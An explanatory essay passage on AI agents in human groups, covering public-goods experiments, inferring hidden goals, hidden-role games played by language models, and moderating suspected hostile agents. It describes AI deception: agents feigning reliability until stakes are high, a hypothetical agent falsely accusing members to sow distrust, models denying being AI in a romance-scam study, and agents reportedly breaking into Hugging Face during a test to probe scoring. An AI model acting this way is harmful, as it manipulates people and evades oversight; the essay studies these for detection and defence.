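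Makovi and colleagues (2023) found that trust in groups of people and machines depends on how much agreement people perceive about cooperative norms. This fits the Bonn experiment, where the possibility of AI use mainly changed what people thought others considered appropriate. In the groups without AI, people considered 7.26 tokens appropriate on average but thought others would say 8.64. When others might use AI, the two figures were 6.47 and 6.61. The possibility of AI use seems to have removed people's overestimate of what others considered appropriate. Telling members what the others really thought wouldn't have restored it and might have backfired.

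### How a random bot can help

An agent can help a group without being clever or kind. Atella-Suri and Kube cite an experiment by Shirado and Christakis (2017), who added bots to networks of people trying to coordinate. Bots in central positions that sometimes behaved randomly helped the whole network coordinate better.

A small example shows how randomness can help. Four players stand in a line, and each has to choose red or green so that no two neighbours match. They have chosen red, green, green, red. The two players in the middle clash, but if either switches, they will clash with their other neighbour instead. Nobody has a reason to switch, so the group is stuck. Suppose the second player is a bot that occasionally chooses at random, and it switches to red. The first player now clashes with the bot and has a reason to switch to green, which gives green, red, green, red and solves the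 problem. A bot that switched all the time would keep undoing the solution, so the amount of randomness matters.

In this example, everyone wants the same outcome, and the group only needs someone to disrupt a bad arrangement. Social dilemmas are harder, but Shirado and Christakis reported in 2020 that simple bots could also increase cooperation in human networks.

The bots' central position is useful because their random moves affect many neighbours, but a disruptive agent in the same position would also affect many. It could try to keep the group from agreeing by switching colours whenever the group was close to a solution. Neighbours who had seen only a few of its moves might not be able to tell it from a helpful bot.

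### Agents that copy people

*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) uses a computer simulation to compare three policies for AI agents and find which would make people more cooperative. Players are in groups of five, and each can put 1 unit into a pot, which is multiplied by *r* and then divided equally among the group. A player who contributes gets back *r*/5 units from their own contribution, which is a net gain only if *r* is above 5.

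The simplest policy requires every AI agent to contribute. This makes everyone richer, but players still get back only *r*/5 of each unit they contribute, however much the agents contribute. The threshold for *r* therefore stays at 5, and the simulated players cooperated no more than before.

Under another policy, agents copy the player they are dealing with. If a share *ρ* of the four other members are copying agents, a player who contributes 1 unit leads them to contribute 4*ρ* units. The player then gets back *r*(1 + 4*ρ*)/5, and so gains by contributing if *r* is above 5/(1 + 4*ρ*).

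| Copying agents among the four other members | Contributing pays if *r* is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1 |

The simulations matched this formula. In effect, each player faces partners who reciprocate immediately, so free-riding no longer pays.

The remaining policy lets players control the agents around them. The players quickly set the agents to contribute but kept their own money. This cost the players nothing, because the agents paid their own contributions. Hintze and Adami compare it to a driver who could program other people's cars to let them merge.

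However, real principals usually control an agent that spends their own money. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), people programmed delegates to play the collective-risk game, where missing the target can cost everyone their savings. As the title indicates, the delegates mostly solved the problem, though not very precisely. Since people's own savings were at stake, they had much less reason to free-ride than the players in the simulation.

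The study later appeared in the journal *npj Complexity*. The university news item *Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026) announced that AI agents "override natural human greed", but no people took part in the study. Its simulated players evolved to maximise their payoffs, whereas most people also care about norms and about what others give.

Copying would also be difficult to put into practice. A principal who had to fund an agent's contributions would do better with an agent that gave nothing, so someone would have to enforce the policy. The agents would also need to see what each person contributes, which would be impossible in a group where members see only the total.

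The formula helps explain why the matching bot in the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues had so little effect. With four players, a single agent that copied one person exactly would lower the threshold from 4 to 2, but the pot grew by a factor of only 1.5. Two such agents would have been enough, because they would have lowered the threshold to 1.33. The actual bot was even weaker than a single exact copier because it matched the group's average. If a participant gave one extra token every round, the bot would eventually give about a third of a token more, so the participant would get back only about half of the extra token.

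### Suspecting one member or all of them

The Bonn experiment and the one by Mutzner and colleagues are the hardest to reconcile. Both used four-player public goods games, and neither let participants see what any particular member had done. Yet the possibility that others were using AI lowered contributions in one, while an actual AI player made no difference in the other.

Feedback may explain part of this. The Bonn participants made a single decision based only on their beliefs, whereas the other participants could learn from the group's total after every round. But feedback can't be the whole explanation, because contributions in the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues were similar from the start, before participants had received any feedback.

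The difference may lie in whom people could suspect. A participant who knew that the fourth player was an AI had no particular reason to think differently of the two human partners. In Bonn, any of the other three might have been following a machine's advice, so doubts about AI became doubts about every person in the group. This would also explain why participants felt less close to the others. If so, a forum with one labelled agent is at less risk than one whose members suspect each other of having AI write their posts. However, no experiment has compared the two situations directly, and the difference could also come from the participants, the instructions or chance.

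An agent's effect on cooperation also depends on what it does. A chatty teammate competes for people's attention in a way that a bot silently putting tokens into a pot does not. The steering system took over the concessions that drivers use to show goodwill. In the simulations, agents helped when they based their contributions on what people did. These findings suggest that groups should keep people's own contributions visible and limit how much an agent talks, but researchers have not tested that combination.

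### What a hostile agent could do

Hardly any of the agents in these studies had a hidden hostile goal. The talkative teammate's job was to take part in the discussion, the network bots followed simple rules, and the steering system was meant to steer. The closest thing to a hostile participant was the free-riding bot in the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues. Its strategy was secret and bad for the group, but it could only withhold tokens. Because it couldn't talk, change its strategy or choose when to withhold them, its failure to damage cooperation is weak evidence about agents that can do these things.

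Research on hidden AI teammates suggests that talking would make a difference. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) found that AI personas could change a group's norms, and how safe members felt speaking up, without anyone recognising them as AI. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to AI changed the language people used with each other, what they paid attention to and how cohesive their teams were. If agents can have these effects without trying to do harm, an agent that was trying to do harm could presumably have larger effects.

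Suppose an agent wants the members of its group to stop trusting each other, and members can see only total contributions. The agent could keep a clean record by contributing its full share every round, while privately telling the others that someone is cheating. If members know only that the other three contributed 120 tokens in total, nobody can prove the agent wrong. The people would then give less because they suspect each other, and the falling total would seem to confirm the accusation.

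## Whether hidden goals can be read from behaviour

People who suspect that an agent is turning them against each other need to know what it wants. Finding out that it is an AI is a separate and often easier task, as the Velvet Vale case showed. On the hidden-type view, enough observation should eventually reveal an agent's goal too. Researchers who plan for any behaviour doubt this, especially for agents that could do serious damage.

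### How quickly evidence adds up

Suppose a reliable agent cooperates in 90 per cent of rounds and an unreliable one in 70 per cent, and an observer starts with even odds that an agent is reliable. After each move, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a reliable agent would make the move divided by the probability that an unreliable one would. The ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, for cooperation and 0.1/0.3, or one third, for defection, so one defection cancels out more than four cooperative moves.

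Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. If the agent really is reliable, the logarithm of the odds grows each round by an average of

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.116.

The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the observer needs 4.6/0.116, or about 40 rounds on average, to reach odds of 99 to 1. An observer who initially thought only one agent in ten was reliable would need almost 60. If the unreliable type cooperated only 20 per cent of the time, like the hostile agents in an earlier example, about five rounds would be enough.

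Two bots that trade every second could play 40 rounds in under a minute, but a volunteer maintainer who gets one contribution a month from an agent would need more than three years to see 40 contributions.

An agent with hidden goals can imitate the reliable type until the stakes are high enough. Before then, as in any pooling equilibrium, its moves are no evidence of which of the two it is. They do make the observer more and more certain that the agent isn't the openly unreliable type, and the observer could easily mistake this for evidence that it is safe.

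### Different goals behind the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring an agent's goals from its actions. It has an identification problem because many different goals make the same actions optimal, and more data about those actions can't show which goal the agent has. Complete indifference is the extreme case, since it makes every action equally good and therefore fits any record of behaviour.

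More realistic goals can be just as hard to tell apart. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a 0.9 chance of another round, a purely selfish agent cooperates with a grim partner because cooperating gives it a higher expected payoff. An agent with something like guilt and an agent building trust for a later theft also cooperate, so all three have perfect records.

An agent's beliefs and abilities also make its goals harder to infer from its behaviour. If it leaves a shared account alone, it may not want the money, it may think someone is watching, or it may not have worked out how to access the account.

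Even opposite goals can produce similar behaviour. In the party games Mafia and Werewolf, a few players secretly belong to a hostile group, called wolves in Werewolf, that kills someone each night. Every day, all the players discuss who might belong to it and vote one suspect out. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) had language models play a version with a jester, a role that traditionally wins by getting itself voted out, whereas wolves try to avoid this. Yet 95 to 100 per cent of the wolves' statements and 90 to 100 per cent of the jesters' were deceptive. Average suspicion rose from 0.70 for wolves who spoke early in the day to 0.83 for those who spoke late, and from 0.68 to 0.81 for jesters. For ordinary villagers, it never exceeded 0.35. The other players were good at noticing deception, but this didn't tell them what the deceiver wanted, so they could help a jester by mistaking it for a wolf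 and voting it out.

Investigators faced a similar problem after a real attack. According to Mail.ru, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test in July 2026, and OpenAI accepted responsibility. The agents might have wanted to steal the test answers or to find out how the test awarded points, and either goal could have led them to Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to infer the motive from records of the agents' actions, reasoning and messages. Even with these records, METR concluded in its August 2026 report only that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand the scoring. The victim of such an attack would normally have far less evidence.

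### Situations that tell goals apart

An observer can learn more by looking for situations in which the candidate goals lead to different actions, such as an announced last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A selfish agent defects in that round, while an agent with enough guilt still cooperates. If each type acts as predicted 95 per cent of the time, cooperation in a last round has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19 in favour of guilt, and cooperation in two such rounds has a ratio of 361. Ordinary rounds, in which both types act alike, give a ratio of 1 however many are observed.

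Varying the stakes also helps. If an agent cooperates in a single round, with no future rounds to consider, the weight it puts on not exploiting its partner must be at least the temptation payoff minus the 3 it gets for mutual cooperation. If it cooperates when the temptation is 5 or 8 but defects when it is 12, the weight is between 5 and 9. An observer who never offers more than 8 learns only that the weight is at least 5, which gives little assurance about how the agent will act if it later controls an account worth 5,000.

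To expose an agent that is waiting for a big opportunity, a tester has to offer something that looks like one while keeping the possible loss small. This is another form of simulation, and it fails if the agent recognises the test.

Observers can also change who is affected, as Kumar and colleagues did when they replaced the person in their trust games with a random device. But someone had to suspect that an attitude towards people influenced the choices before they could design this comparison, because tests can only separate goals that somebody has thought of.

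### Finding hidden opponents in games

Hidden-role games are useful experiments because the researchers know who was on which side. They can also test spotting an AI separately from spotting an enemy. In *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025), people played 21 games of Mafia by text with one AI agent in each group. The players knew that one player was an AI but not which one. When asked afterwards, 59.6 per cent named it correctly, compared with about 15 per cent for random guesses.

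The agent ran on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and its messages averaged 11 words, while people's averaged 4. A simple classifier trained on labelled messages scored 0.98 out of 1 at separating the AI's messages from people's, and 0.88 at separating mafia from bystanders. The AI's style was therefore easier to recognise than a player's side. A more capable model would probably imitate people's style better.

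Identifying a hidden opponent from a transcript is harder. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, gave GPT-4 Turbo transcripts of Mafia games and asked it to name the two mafia players. It named at least one correctly in 52 per cent of games played by language models and 59 per cent of games played by people. Random guesses would have achieved 38 and 40 per cent, respectively. Detection improved as the games went on, rising in the games between models from 31 per cent after one day to 69 per cent after three, when there were more votes and deaths to analyse.

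Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people do. The gap of 6 percentage points could be due to chance, since it comes from 35 games between models and 28 between people. The models also wrote far more than people, so the detector was comparing very different kinds of text.

Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, found some evidence that people deceive better than language models do. They used Avalon, a game in which players vote on who goes on each quest and hidden evil players can secretly make it fail. Suppose two of five players are evil. A quest by Alice and Bob fails, and so does one by Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain exactly one evil player, so Eve, the fifth player, is innocent. Four combinations of evil players remain possible, and Eve can't tell from these results alone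 which is correct.

Smaller reasoning models got even this example wrong. Rahimirad and colleagues therefore built an agent in which a language model reads the conversation while a separate program, trained on more than 100,000 earlier games, tracks the probability that each player is evil. Three copies of the agent and one person played on the good side against two evil humans and won 10 of 15 games. When a reasoning model from OpenAI replaced the agent, the good side won 4 of 15. Fifteen games each are too few to be sure of the difference, but the agent was significantly better than the human players at judging which teams contained an evil player. Its estimates were less certain for human opponents than for language models, so Rahimirad and colleagues think people deceive better.

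This success supports the hidden-type view, but it came under ideal conditions. The agent could rely on there being exactly two evil players with known goals, and it had a huge record of similar games. Nobody has any of this for a new AI agent on a mailing list.

### What a tell reveals

A suspicious way of talking doesn't necessarily reveal a hostile goal. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, compared statements by wolves and ordinary villagers in 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between language models. Five models that judged the statements were right 61 to 70 per cent of the time. Wolves used more language of both certainty and uncertainty. Models given a wolf's identity but told to speak with a villager's aim still used more language of certainty. So part of the difference may come from what wolves know or are told they are, rather than from what they are trying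 to achieve.

Lies are also ambiguous evidence of an agent's goals. *Looking Into The Past* (2026) points out that players on both sides of the game Avalon may lie. Merlin, who is on the good side, has to hide his identity because his team can lose if the other side discovers it. An AI agent might likewise give a false answer to protect its principal's private information.

Behavioural signs of a hidden goal can also disappear. *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) analysed 7,416 Mafia games between copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. After each game, the agents rewrote their strategy notes and passed them on to the next generation. In the first generation, citizens said they were citizens in 91 per cent of their opening statements, while mafia members made that claim in only 30 per cent of theirs. An opening statement without the claim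 was therefore almost 8 times as likely from a mafia member as from a citizen (0.70/0.09). The first day's vote hit a mafia member in 13 of 23 games, three times as often as chance would predict.

This clue nearly disappeared within two generations because most citizens stopped making the announcement. Eventually only 13 per cent of citizens made it, compared with 0.6 per cent of the mafia, so staying silent was only 1.14 times as likely for a mafia member as for a citizen (0.994/0.87). Citizens may have stopped because the mafia was more likely to kill those who announced themselves, though Huang and Xiao didn't test this explanation. In a separate test with 16 players, agents with no notes did better than agents with sixty generations of accumulated advice. A community that learned to recognise suspicious agents last year may therefore be relying on signs that no longer identify them, even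 if the hostile agents haven't changed.

### A week of texting

In these games, everyone knows that somebody is hiding something. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025; later at USENIX Security 2026) studied people who had no such warning. For a week, 22 people texted with two partners in what they thought was a study of how people form relationships online. One partner was a person with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both used methods from romance scams to try to win the participants' trust.

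On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of participants (ten of 22) and the human 18 per cent (four). Participants also trusted the AI significantly more. The size of the AI's advantage is uncertain because the two partners recommended different apps, the group was small and the human partners weren't real scammers. It is much clearer that the AI passed as a person. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that only one of the 22 participants worked out without help that they were talking to an AI.

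Some others had doubts but dismissed them. When the agent forgot a participant's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted the excuse. One participant asked whether it was using AI to write its answers and believed its explanation that it was typing between work projects. But once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one.

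Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were. Hindsight bias could explain why the signs looked obvious afterwards, but not why people chose correctly. If all 22 had chosen by tossing a coin, the chance of at least 20 being right would have been about 1 in 16,500, so the messages must have contained evidence.

A low prior explains the change better. Suppose a week of messages is 50 times as likely if the sender is an AI as if the sender is human. Someone who thinks that one online acquaintance in a thousand is an AI should still put the chance that this sender is one at only about 5 per cent. If they learn that one of their two partners is an AI, and have no other reason to suspect one more than the other, the same messages raise the chance to 98 per cent. A general warning that AI agents may be present could therefore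 make people much better at finding them, as long as the messages contain enough evidence. The 647 raters who looked for ChatGPT's decisions also knew that one of each pair came from an AI, but the decisions alone gave them little evidence.

Asking directly is less reliable. The agent in the study denied being an AI. In more recent tests described by Greenberg, in which newer models played human characters, Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI. Claude Opus 5 didn't admit it when simply asked, but did when someone objected that deceiving people was unethical. Anthropic replied that the original study had used a model that was no longer available, and that Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97 per cent of simulated romance scams. The researchers think this figure probably includes conversations that reach a request for money, when the goal is much easier to see.

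Before that point, recognising the AI wouldn't have revealed its goal, since a scammer and a sincere friend both ask about someone's day and listen to the answer. Gressel and colleagues also ran three commercial content filters on 250 artificial conversations from the friendly stages of a romance scam, and none of the filters correctly identified any of them. One filter flagged 98 per cent of artificial tax scams, where the threats are explicit. Gressel and colleagues suggest looking at how a whole conversation develops, for example whether quick intimacy leads to talk of investments. That is a better test, but it gives a clear warning only once money comes up.

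### The cost of wrong accusations

Someone who misses a hostile agent can lose their savings, and a community that misses one can lose control of its shared resources. A false alarm harms someone who did nothing wrong. When Mafia players named the wrong participant as the AI, they were calling a human a machine. One of the filters flagged 19 per cent of the romance-scam conversations, but always for the wrong reason. For example, it classified a friendly remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment, though an innocent person could have written the same message.

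Groups often accuse people for poor reasons. In the games that Eckhaus and colleagues studied, the most talkative players were the most likely to be voted out. Huang and Xiao found that when agents spoke in turn, the group eliminated the first speaker, usually an innocent citizen, 66 per cent more often than chance would predict.

Agreement among agents isn't always a sign that they are right, either. Huang and Xiao looked at days in Mafia games when at least three quarters of the votes went to one player. When agents had written their statements at the same time, without seeing each other's, that player was a mafia member 2.5 times as often as chance would predict. When they had spoken in turn, such lopsided votes were just as common but barely more accurate than chance. Forum moderators should therefore collect members' reports before the members read each other's accusations.

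Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms if hostile agents are rare. If 20 of a forum's 1,000 members are hostile agents, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else will flag 18 hostile agents and 49 innocent members. If the forum bans everyone flagged, almost three quarters of those banned will be innocent.

### Matching the response to the evidence

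A forum has milder options than a ban. It can hold a member's posts for review, or let the member post but not send private messages or change shared files. Let *p* be the probability that the member is hostile. The expected value of a response is *p* times the harm it prevents if the member is hostile, minus (1 − *p*) times the harm it does if the member is innocent. The table uses invented figures to show when each response is best. The last column gives the likelihood ratio the evidence must reach if 2 per cent of members are hostile, as in the example above.

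| Response | Cost to an innocent member | Harm prevented if hostile | Best when *p* is | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review posts | 1 | 30 | 3% to 18% | 1.6 |
| Restrict access | 10 | 70 | 18% to 62.5% | 11 |
| Ban | 60 | 100 | above 62.5% | 82 |

The detector's flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18, which justifies restricting access but not a ban. The missing announcement in the first generation of Mafia games has a ratio of almost 8, which would justify a review. One verdict from a judge that is right 70 per cent of the time about both wolves and villagers has a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, which would also justify a review. After two generations of Mafia, the missing announcement would not justify any of these measures.

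Two flags from independent detectors would have a combined ratio of 18 × 18 = 324, enough for a ban. But detectors that learned from similar texts will probably make the same mistake about the same unusual writer, in which case the second flag adds very little. Someone who faces a ban should be able to see the evidence and reply to it, partly because there may be an innocent explanation that the moderators never considered.

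A maintainer of an open-source project can refuse code without proving who sent it or why. One did so in a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent used false identities in dealing with the maintainer. If the sender turns out to be an honest newcomer, the mistake is easy to correct, because the newcomer can explain the code and resubmit it. Publicly accusing the newcomer of being a malicious AI would be much harder to undo.

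When a hostile member could do more harm, a ban can be the best response even on weaker evidence. If the possible harm in the table's example were ten times as large, and each response prevented ten times as much, a ban would become the best response at a likelihood ratio of about 8. A member at that threshold has a one in seven chance of being hostile, so the forum would ban about six innocent members for every hostile agent in the same position. It would still miss a hostile agent that behaves perfectly until it has a good opportunity to do harm. Limiting what any single member can do, such as how many files they can delete in a day, reduces the possible harm from hostile agents whether or not they show signs of hostility, and it doesn't require accusing anyone.
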